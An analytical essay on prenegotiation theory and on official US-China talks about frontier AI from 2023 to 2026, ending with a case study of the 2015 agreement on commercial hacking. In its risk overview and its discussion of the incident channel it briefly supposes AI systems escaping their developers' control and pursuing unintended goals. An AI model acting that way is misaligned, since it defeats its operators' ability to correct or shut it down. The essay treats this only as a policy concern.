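# Prenegotiation conditions for a binding US-China agreement on frontier AI risk

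## What prenegotiation is, and what would make an AI agreement binding

Prenegotiation is the phase of diplomacy that begins when a government considers negotiating and ends when formal talks open or the governments drop the idea. During this phase, officials work out whether they want to negotiate, about what, with whom and through which channel. Scholars began to treat it as a separate subject in the 1980s, partly because most accounts of negotiation assumed that the parties had already agreed to meet. The United States and China have no binding agreement on frontier AI, so the questions officials address in prenegotiation are still open for them.

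Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A treaty might address four main risks. The first is misuse by criminals, terrorists or states, who could use a model to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. The second is loss of human control, in which a system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down. The third is military escalation, since commanders who rely on AI may have less time to think or may mistake an automated system's action for a deliberate attack. The fourth is a race in which each side, afraid of falling behind, builds and deploys systems faster than researchers can learn to make them safe. These risks call for quite different treaties, since a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, for example, would not stop a hacker from misusing a stolen model.

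### Where the phase begins and ends

In "Prenegotiation: Phases and Functions" (1989), the negotiation scholar I. William Zartman says prenegotiation begins when at least one party considers negotiation as a policy option and communicates this to the others. It ends when the parties agree to formal negotiations or when one of them gives up on the idea. In between, they move from "conflicting unilateral solutions for a mutual problem" to a joint search for an answer. *Negotiating in the Balkans* (Pantev 2000) lists this definition alongside several rival ones.

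Zartman also listed what the parties accomplish in this period. They assess how risky it would be to negotiate, and may lower the risk by exchanging information. They estimate what they would lose by making concessions, and what they would lose if negotiations failed, before anyone has made a firm commitment. They look for signs of requitement, the expectation that the other side will answer a concession with one of its own, because they fear it will accept the concession and give nothing in return. They build support at home, which can mean changing the public image of an adversary, and they may quietly help supporters of a deal in the other government do the same. They reject the least promising options and choose who will take part. Sometimes they suspend part of the conflict to test trust.

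Suppose an American official wants to propose a joint limit on the training of very large AI models. The official does not know whether Beijing would read the offer as a trap, whether American companies would fight it, or whether China would make a concession in return. It would be reckless to find out by presenting a draft treaty, and prenegotiation offers a less risky way.

Harold Saunders was a US assistant secretary of state who had helped bring about the 1978 Camp David Accords between Egypt and Israel. In *Pre-Negotiation Phase*, Saunders (1984) described four stages, in which the parties define the problem, commit themselves to a negotiated settlement, arrange the talks, and finally negotiate. Before committing itself, a party has to judge that the status quo no longer serves it well, that the elements of a fair settlement exist, and that the balance of forces leaves room for one.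 Saunders warned that the early stages may take more time and effort than the negotiation.

Janice Gross Stein, who edited the book containing Zartman's chapter, regarded prenegotiation as separate from negotiation but as a strong influence on it. In Stein's case studies, as Pantev quotes them, the parties used prenegotiation to set broad boundaries and identify participants, and in at least half the cases they specified an agenda. Even where the agenda remained rough, they had learned what the negotiations would exclude.

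Camp David shows why the last point matters. A student essay for E-International Relations, which draws on Stein's account, describes a failed first round of preparation in 1977 that involved the United States, the Soviet Union, Egypt, Syria, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the Palestine Liberation Organisation and Israel. The second round included only Egypt, Israel and the United States, which was both participant and third party, and the organisers cut or postponed the most controversial issues. By Stein's account, neither Egypt nor Israel would commit to negotiating until it knew the participants, boundaries and agenda.

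These scholars disagree partly about when prenegotiation begins and ends. Saunders starts it earliest, before any decision to negotiate, while each government is still working out what its problem is. Zartman starts it when a government signals interest in negotiating. The diplomacy scholar Raymond Cohen starts it later still, and counts only the contacts that prepare for a negotiation the parties have already agreed to. Cohen reasonably worried that a looser definition would take in the whole history of a relationship, but the narrow one leaves out the period when governments decide whether to negotiate, which is the period of most interest for frontier AI. The scholars differ less about when prenegotiation ends. Zartman ends it once the parties agree to negotiate, while Saunders also includes arranging the talks, when arguments over agenda and terminology can drag on.

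They also disagree about whether prenegotiation is the first part of negotiation or separate from it. Pantev found no proof that this dispute affects practice, which is probably right for diplomats, but it does affect how an outsider should judge the results. If prenegotiation is the opening phase, an episode that leads to no talks has failed. But on Stein's view, leaders may enter it to avoid a crisis, or for benefits that don't depend on reaching an agreement, and they may get what they wanted without ever negotiating.

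### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Negotiation proper is the exchange of offers over terms. Zartman and Maureen Berman put the border between prenegotiation and negotiation at a "turning point of seriousness", when each party sees the other as serious about finding a negotiated solution, though they admitted that the border is blurry. The practical difference is that a government faces public consequences for walking out of formal talks but may face very few for letting an exploratory contact lapse.

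Dialogue without a goal is harder to distinguish from prenegotiation, because the meetings can look identical. *Processes for Impasse Resolution* (Wagner, 1991) compares two designs for unofficial workshops between adversaries. In Jay Rothman's design, mid-level officials first reframe the conflict by separating each side's stated positions from its underlying needs. They then invent possible solutions, and finally settle the agenda, venue and participants for official talks. They should have the authority to set up those talks if the idea looks feasible. The older workshops, which Wagner associates with Doob, resemble Rothman's first step but are an end in themselves, and their participants may lack that authority. When Wagner wrote, Rothman's design had mainly been used in a training seminar for diplomats from thirteen countries, and nobody had yet applied all of it to a real conflict.

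The same test applies to the US-China AI Dialogue, the official channel that the two governments set up in September 2026. The dialogue is prenegotiation if at least one government is using it to decide whether to negotiate and has let the other know. Merely exchanging views doesn't qualify, however senior the officials are.

Diplomats sort such meetings by who attends. Track 1 is for officials, Track 1.5 is for officials and private experts, and Track 2 is for private experts only. The track does not determine whether a meeting counts as prenegotiation. Scientists from the two sides can help prepare for a negotiation if officials who are considering one listen to them afterwards, while official delegations can read prepared statements to each other for years without preparing for one. Rothman's workshop, which put officials in an unofficial setting with an outside expert to guide them, is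 closest to Track 1.5.

Attending talks is weak evidence of a party's intentions. *Getting to the Table* (Laue, 1992) lists a dozen reasons why parties negotiate, and solving the problem is only one of them. They may also want to stall, save face, gather intelligence on the other side or unify their own. A government that is behind in a technology has an obvious reason to ask about the other side's safety methods, while one that is ahead may want to prolong the talks without result.

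Preparation inside one government, such as an interagency study of treaty options, is useful and may mark the moment at which that government first considers negotiating. But if no foreign official hears of it, it does nothing to reduce the other side's uncertainty, and requitement cannot develop when one party does not know that anything is on offer. Zartman requires a party to communicate its interest, so until that happens, prenegotiation has at most begun on one side.

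### Binding, political, verified, enforced

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whether in one document or several and "whatever its particular designation". Its preamble notes that *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that parties must keep their agreements in good faith, is universally recognized. China has joined the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law.

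Under the US State Department's test, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the parties intend a legal obligation. Neither its title nor the lack of a dispute-settlement clause is decisive. The department's example of a document without legal force is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs made promises about borders and human rights that carried only political or moral weight.

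Precision also matters, mainly as evidence of intent. The department's example of language too vague to bind is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". A pledge to promote the safe and beneficial development of AI would very likely fail for the same reason. A duty to notify the other government within two days whenever an AI system escapes its developer's control would be much more likely to bind, because each side could tell whether the other had complied. Under the same rules, though, some very general articles of the UN Charter bind states because the parties meant them to.

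A political commitment is a joint statement or promise that creates no legal obligation, so breaking one does not trigger the international rules on state responsibility for breach. In practice, the difference between a political commitment and a binding agreement can be modest. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, point out that international law relies heavily on informal enforcement through reciprocity and reputation, and that nonbinding agreements often work in much the same way. They collected more than three thousand American examples and concluded that most of the consequential international agreements of the three most recent administrations had been nonbinding. This is partly because a president can make a nonbinding agreement on practically any topic without the approval of Congress, whereas a formal treaty needs the consent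 of two-thirds of the senators present.

There is a serious case against insisting on a binding text. A political commitment is quicker to make, is easier to revise as the technology changes, and may constrain the two governments nearly as well. But a binding text gives officials on both sides a legal duty to cite when a later leader wants to ignore the promise, and each government can judge the other's seriousness partly by the work it puts into making one. Neither argument is decisive, and how much the legal form adds depends on how far each side expects the other to treat it as a constraint.

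Whether an agreement is binding is also separate from verification, which is how each party checks that the other complies, and from enforcement, which is what happens to a party that doesn't. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds both the United States and China but has no inspection system. American officials treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of non-binding political commitments, yet international inspectors checked Iran's compliance in detail. Great powers enforce agreements with each other mostly through retaliation, since no court could make Washington or Beijing stop training a model.

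### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

Theorists of cooperation in the 1980s argued roughly that two governments find agreement easier when they expect to deal with each other for decades, because each has a reason not to cheat if cheating will bring retaliation later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but added that states must choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are nearly always several that both would prefer to none.

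In Fearon's model, two states bargain over two possible deals, *x* and *y*, where *x* is larger than *y*. Any deal *z*, between 0 and 1, is worth *z* to state 1 and 1 − *z* to state 2, so state 1 prefers *x* and state 2 prefers *y*. In the bargaining phase, each state holds out for its preferred deal, losing *c₁* or *c₂* per unit of time, until one gives in. In the enforcement phase, the chosen deal is in force and either state may cheat. A cheater earns *a*, which is more than 1, for the time Δ it takes the other side to notice, and then cooperation ends for good. Leaders discount the future at rate *r*, which is low if they are patient or expect the arrangement to last.

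A deal *z* survives the enforcement phase if

*r*Δ ≤ the smaller of ln[(*a* + *c₁*) / (*a* − *z*)] and ln[(*a* + *c₂*) / (*a* − (1 − *z*))].

Patience and quick detection both make the left side smaller, and so easier to keep under the limit. If detection is slow enough, no deal can last. The two states can foresee this, so they have no reason to bargain seriously.

When both deals would survive, patience has a second effect. In the outcomes of the model that involve delay, the average wait for an agreement is

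*T* = (*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c₁* + *c₂* − (*x* − *y*)]).

Here *r* is in the denominator, so the wait grows as *r* shrinks. If a deal will govern the next thirty years, a state gains far more from getting the better version than it loses by holding out another year. In Fearon's illustration, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, both costs are 5 and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. The states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average wait is one year. With a 5 percent discount rate, the average wait doubles to two years and the chance of agreement within the first year falls to about 39 percent.

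The history of arms control fits the model reasonably well. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and arms-control bargaining was not serious. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty dealt with nuclear tests that each side could detect for itself. Reconnaissance satellites then let each side count the other's missiles. In the SALT I talks, which produced the 1972 agreements on missile defences and offensive missiles, the hard part was settling who would back down on which numbers. Fearon does not attribute all of this to monitoring, however. Some American officials in the 1950s preferred to keep racing because they thought the Soviet economy would falter first.

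There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Governments can usually compromise between two proposals, and once the model allows for that, bargaining theory no longer makes a clear prediction about delay. Fearon also checked the argument against cases only in a preliminary way. Finally, the argument concerns how long leaders expect a deal to last, not its legal form. Governments might bargain less hard over a binding treaty that is easy to leave than over a political commitment that everyone expects to last.

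Still, governments that make an agreement binding generally want it to last, and frontier AI adds another difficulty because the balance between the two countries may shift while they talk. In later, related work, Tingley found that when one side expects to grow stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength, and a longer expected future then makes costly conflict more likely. A fixed and fairly short term might ease both problems. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time. But a short term also gives each side less reason to comply.

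A binding agreement therefore needs more preparation than a joint statement. Two governments that want a joint statement can leave contentious wording vague. If they want a binding agreement, they need to know beforehand that compliance can be checked, which few of the many possible deals are worth arguing over, and whether the other side's negotiators can secure ratification. Where leaders think monitoring is infeasible, Fearon expects one of three things: discussions about how to make it feasible, vague agreements that serve some other political purpose, or no bargaining at all. The first can be useful prenegotiation, but outsiders can easily confuse it with the second.

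Research on prenegotiation and the history of arms control suggest eight conditions that would help prenegotiation lead to a binding agreement on frontier AI. Some come from ripeness theory, which Pruitt (2015) describes in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* as concerning what goes on in leaders' minds as they move toward negotiation. Nobody has shown that all eight are necessary.

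- The two governments agree closely enough on what the problem is.
- Neither believes that it can win the AI race at a bearable cost.
- Leaders feel the harm, or the threat of it, strongly enough to act, with or without a catastrophe.
- Both see a way out, including some means of checking compliance.
- They have a channel in which to explore terms without committing themselves.
- They can take small first steps, such as a hotline, and see them repaid.
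- Each has representatives who can speak for it and make a commitment last.
- They can keep AI risk apart from their quarrels over chips, trade and Taiwan.

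## Official US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have held one publicly known meeting devoted entirely to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. They have otherwise discussed AI at leaders' summits and, in September 2026, alongside trade talks. After each meeting, the two governments published separate accounts, usually with only a few sentences on AI. The differences between these accounts are often the best evidence of what officials did and didn't agree on.

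### From Woodside to Lima, 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between the governments. China's foreign ministry listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. Neither government gave a date for the talks, named the officials who would attend or specified which risks they would discuss. The leaders did not pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, although some newspapers had predicted that they would.

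American and Chinese officials took six months to arrange a meeting, which was held in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Two technology officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science ministry and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. The choice of a specialist in US relations to lead the delegation may mean that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of the wider relationship, although foreign ministries often lead this sort of dialogue whatever its subject.

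Before the meeting, American officials told reporters not to expect a joint statement and said that US technology policy was not up for negotiation. Afterwards, the White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and wanted to keep lines of communication open. China also called the exchange constructive and said both sides had recognized risks as well as opportunities, but it said it had protested American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides set no date for another meeting. That August, Chinese officials spoke of holding a second round at a suitable time, but none took place under Biden.

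Biden and Xi made the one substantive commitment of this period in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words and added that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in such decisions, so the main change was that China made the commitment too. It was a political commitment, and the leaders did not define human control or say how either side could check it. They also left open how far AI could shape the warnings and advice given to a leader deciding whether to launch.

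The official talks then stopped. Biden left office in January 2025. When Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, the Chinese account named AI as a promising area for cooperation but did not announce any meeting on it. In May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks, an AFP report in The Standard concluded that little further cooperation had followed the nuclear statement.

### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

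During Trump's state visit to China from May 13 to 15, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, chiefly to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) then announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the fall. The following Tuesday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Standard reported that Guo described its purpose much more broadly than Bessent had, as making AI serve human progress and the common well-being.

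Outside opinion of the visit was mixed. An assessment published by Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited it with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written by specialists for DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Events that summer partly supported these doubts. According to Asia Times (2026), news of a planned AI dialogue first emerged on July 21. In mid-September, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody had signed anything.

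Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, discussed AI with a Chinese delegation under Vice-Premier He Lifeng on Sunday, September 20, in New York, where they had met for trade talks. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI after several on economics. Bessent gave more detail, announcing that the United States had proposed a mechanism for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. According to Bessent's account in Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the two sides had agreed to a formal channel with an emergency hotline and wanted a common view of major risks such as AI agents that escape control. They would meet again in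 Shenzhen in November.

China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue between the two countries. They had already held talks on AI in Geneva more than two years earlier, so the ministry presumably meant the first under the new arrangement. Its wording still suggests that Beijing does not treat the 2026 talks as a second round of the old ones. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that there had been very little time in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specific questions in November. The account's own suggestions for the November agenda, which Wallstreetcn reprinted as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, were unusually concrete. It wanted the governments to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly and with what information, and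 what should happen if one of them fails to report.

Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York talks and met Trump at the White House on September 24. Shortly before the summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The leaders' agreement was narrow even by that standard. The White House published the American text in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

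| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

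The accounts match closely enough that officials probably settled the wording together. The two governments visibly disagree only over the technology's name. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese officials kept calling it artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that on September 28 Guo expressed willingness to keep talking through the "AI" dialogue and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology. Officials can hold a dialogue while using different names, but a binding text would need an agreed definition.

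Neither account mentions limits on AI systems, verification or an intention to negotiate. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Beijing's one-page summary of the summit also gave little detail, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The summary did record a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

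The day before the summit, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China instead started with alerts, which is easier because a government can agree to pass on warnings without giving up anything it wants to build.

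### The Shenzhen meeting and the missing November round

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Reuters, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He cautioned that American and Chinese interests would not always align.

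China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for broader cooperation in trade, science and other fields, and for careful management of differences. It attributes the specific plans for AI to Bessent. Since May, American officials have usually described particular measures, while Chinese officials have endorsed cooperation in general terms. The main exception is Yuyuan Tantian's list, which does not bind the Chinese government.

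Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026). According to the same account, Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

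The next day, back in Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a more definite account, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Reuters' report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also includes two narrower versions of the promise, one that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and another that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

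A rule covering any military decision might apply to a drone that picks its own target, or to software that intercepts an incoming missile faster than a person could react. A rule covering only the launch of major operations would apply to neither, and would forbid something neither government is likely to want anyway. "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's "control", because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision without necessarily controlling it.

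Another problem is that the agreement rests on Bessent's word. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no agreement on military decisions. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the commitment. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since Chinese summaries often omit what an American official considers the main result. But if a Chinese commander ignored the understanding, Washington would have no Chinese text to cite. As of November 28, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

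It is also unclear what happened to the November round, which both governments had announced in September. The Korea Times report took the American phrase to mean the leaders' own meeting, and Bessent's speech supports that reading because it presented Shenzhen as the occasion that would advance the dialogue. No public account up to early December describes a separate session with its own delegations. On November 24, five days after the summit, a Caixin opinion article on what the dialogue should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still had a caption that listed the next round as scheduled for November. The summit most likely took the place of the round, though officials could have met without publicity or delayed it.

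Neither government has identified the people who will staff the incident channel. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, and nothing published since has settled the matter. The channel is best regarded as agreed only in principle.

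Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters identified two trade matters for that meeting, final approval of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. Neither government has announced an AI item for the agenda.

### Talks held for their side effects

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, used the phrase "negotiating for side effects" for talks held for reasons other than agreement. His *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) lists several such effects. Talks can keep the parties in contact or take the place of violence. A party can use them to gather intelligence about the other side or to deceive it, for instance by gaining time. Talks can also serve as propaganda and impress third countries. One party may want only these effects while the other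 wants a deal, and a party that wants a deal may welcome them too.

All of this is plausible for the AI talks. Xi's phrase about human control closely echoed speakers at the Security Council, and Roytburg suggests that it let Beijing appear as the responsible party while Trump claimed that China shared the American hands-off approach. China was courting other countries at the time and had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries in July. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups when the United States and nine others signed their own AI declaration in November. Being seen to talk has some value for both governments with this wider audience.

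Gathering intelligence is another likely motive, since exchanging testing methods would reveal something about each side's laboratories. Because the trade negotiators run the AI talks, either government could also use the talks to keep the wider relationship calm. Some side effects would be useful even without a treaty. For example, if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory into American networks, a working line to Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

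Motives are hard to observe, but preparation gives some evidence of them. A government that seriously intends to negotiate will usually send people who understand the technology, agree on an agenda beforehand, exchange draft text and set the next date. Two conferences held in Geneva in 1958 illustrate why staffing matters. That summer, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists wrote a joint report on how to detect nuclear tests, and formal test-ban talks opened in October. In November, delegations met to discuss preventing surprise attacks. The Western side came mainly with technical and military experts, the Soviet side wanted to discuss political measures, and the conference broke up in December without agreement. Two cases prove little, but the staffing probably reflected what the governments wanted more than it caused the outcome, which makes it useful as a sign of their intentions.

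By these measures, the 2024 Geneva talks were weak. Technical staff attended, more clearly on the American side, but the agenda was broad, the Americans had ruled out a joint statement, and the delegations left without setting a follow-up date. The 2026 talks have a better agenda. The United States proposed a specific mechanism, China accepted it in principle within a week, and Bessent later added testing methods as a topic. The matching sentences from September suggest that officials worked together on text, though only a few lines. The two governments announced a follow-up date, but it seems to have passed without a separate meeting.

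The 2026 talks look worse than Geneva on technical staff. Bessent, Greer and He are far more senior than the officials who met in 2024 and closer to their presidents, which helps in getting a decision. But someone has to define the "serious incident" that would trigger a warning, and neither government has announced a technical delegation to do it. Technical staffing is probably the most informative of the four signs, because assigning scarce experts to months of detailed work takes them away from other things, while a leader can easily announce a date. The absence of a public draft is less informative, since governments drafting an agreement would have good reason to keep it secret.

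On September 22, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the Washington summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Reports of the November summit show much the same contrast, including in the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

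Roytburg takes the September statements as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match. That may be so, but a simpler explanation is that a president who opposes new rules for the industry can consistently support all three measures American officials have described: warnings about incidents, an exchange of testing methods, and human involvement in military decisions. None of these would require an American company to build a smaller model or delay a release. If this explanation is right, the talks could go well and still not lead toward limits on frontier AI.

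The Geneva meeting was a dialogue, and the Lima meeting produced a political commitment that both sides published. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions may be another political commitment, but only one side has announced it. The incident channel would be a confidence-building measure, and the governments have gone through something like prenegotiation over it, because Washington made a proposal and Beijing responded. Zartman's definition of prenegotiation requires an interest in negotiating, and neither government has publicly signalled that interest for a binding agreement on frontier AI.

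## Agreeing on what the problem is

Neither government has offered to negotiate limits on frontier AI, perhaps partly because they have not settled what the limits would be for. Saunders put defining the problem first, before any commitment to talk. Two governments meet this condition when both can describe a problem that they share and that talks could reduce. They don't need to agree on what caused it, who is to blame or how to fix it.

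Suppose the fleets of two countries have nearly emptied the same sea of fish. Even if the countries blame each other and want very different quotas, they have something to negotiate about as long as both accept that the fish are disappearing because nobody limits the total catch. But if one thinks the problem is foreign boats in its own waters, they have a border dispute, and talks about quotas will probably fail.

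An agenda is easier to agree on than a definition of the problem, because it is only a list of subjects. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI without specifying any risk. A position is what one government wants from the other, such as an end to export controls on chips. Governments often present a position as though it were a definition. If American officials define the problem as Chinese companies copying American models, Beijing could accept that definition only by admitting that the accusation is true.

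### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The two governments got past this obstacle once before, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an agreement on hacking in September 2015. Two years earlier, American complaints had covered almost every kind of Chinese hacking. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, describes how newspapers, the Pentagon and FireEye itself accused China's military of breaking into companies and government networks. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Then Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked details of America's own hacking, and Beijing could call the complaints hypocritical. As long as the problem was cyber espionage in general, the two governments had little to negotiate, because both practised it and neither meant to stop.

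American officials concentrated on one part of it. They treated spying for national security as something all states do, and objected to states hacking private companies to help their own companies compete. This distinction suited the United States, which said it did not spy for commercial gain. It was less natural for China, where the state controls much of the economy. It also worked against Washington in June 2015, when American officials blamed China for a huge theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the files of federal employees. Under the American distinction, stealing government files for intelligence purposes was permitted, however much damage it did.

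Washington also applied pressure. In May 2014 a grand jury indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American nuclear, metals and solar companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. Tandon's *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014) reported that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies behind serious cyberattacks. On August 30, less than four weeks before Xi's state visit, the Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up a list of Chinese targets for sanctions.

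Glaser and Vitello (2016), in *Xi's First State Visit to US*, judge that this leak was timed to force action before the visit. At about the same time, Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, apparently warned Chinese leaders in Beijing that the dispute would spoil the summit. Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member responsible for domestic security, to Washington from September 9 to 12 for talks that included an all-night session. An anonymous official quoted by Fortune (2015) said the two sides wanted to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit", and Obama did not impose the sanctions before the visit.

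At the summit, each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" meant to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover theft of government secrets, or theft by hackers whom the state neither directed nor knowingly helped. Obama said at the press conference that Xi could not vouch for all 1.3 billion Chinese, and that no president could vouch for every American either (White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

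The two governments described most of the summit in different words, but they published identical text on cyber security. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* (2015) notes that China appeared to accept for the first time the American distinction between commercial theft and the hacking of government networks. Three days earlier, in Seattle, Xi had treated the two as equivalent crimes. He also did not admit that China had done anything wrong, and told the Wall Street Journal that week that its government did not steal commercial secrets in any form. The leaders therefore agreed on a rule without agreeing on whether China had stolen commercial secrets in the past.

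Hacking of American companies did decline, though it is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. A FireEye writer in The Cipher Brief put the figure at just over 30 by early 2015, so roughly half the decline had already happened. FireEye attributed the change to Xi's reorganisation of the military, the public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. Its figures include only the break-ins it detected, so a switch to more careful hackers would have looked much like compliance.

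Later findings were worse. For a 2018 study, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute interviewed officials and security companies and concluded that China was clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Germany and Australia, according to Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency also said that China was violating its agreement with the United States, though he said attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

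Segal and Laskai offer two explanations in *A New Old Threat*. Beijing may never have intended to stop, and may have taken diplomatic credit for a change it was already making, as it shifted the hacking from easily detected military hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have complied until the first Trump administration's tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain. The public evidence does not settle which is right.

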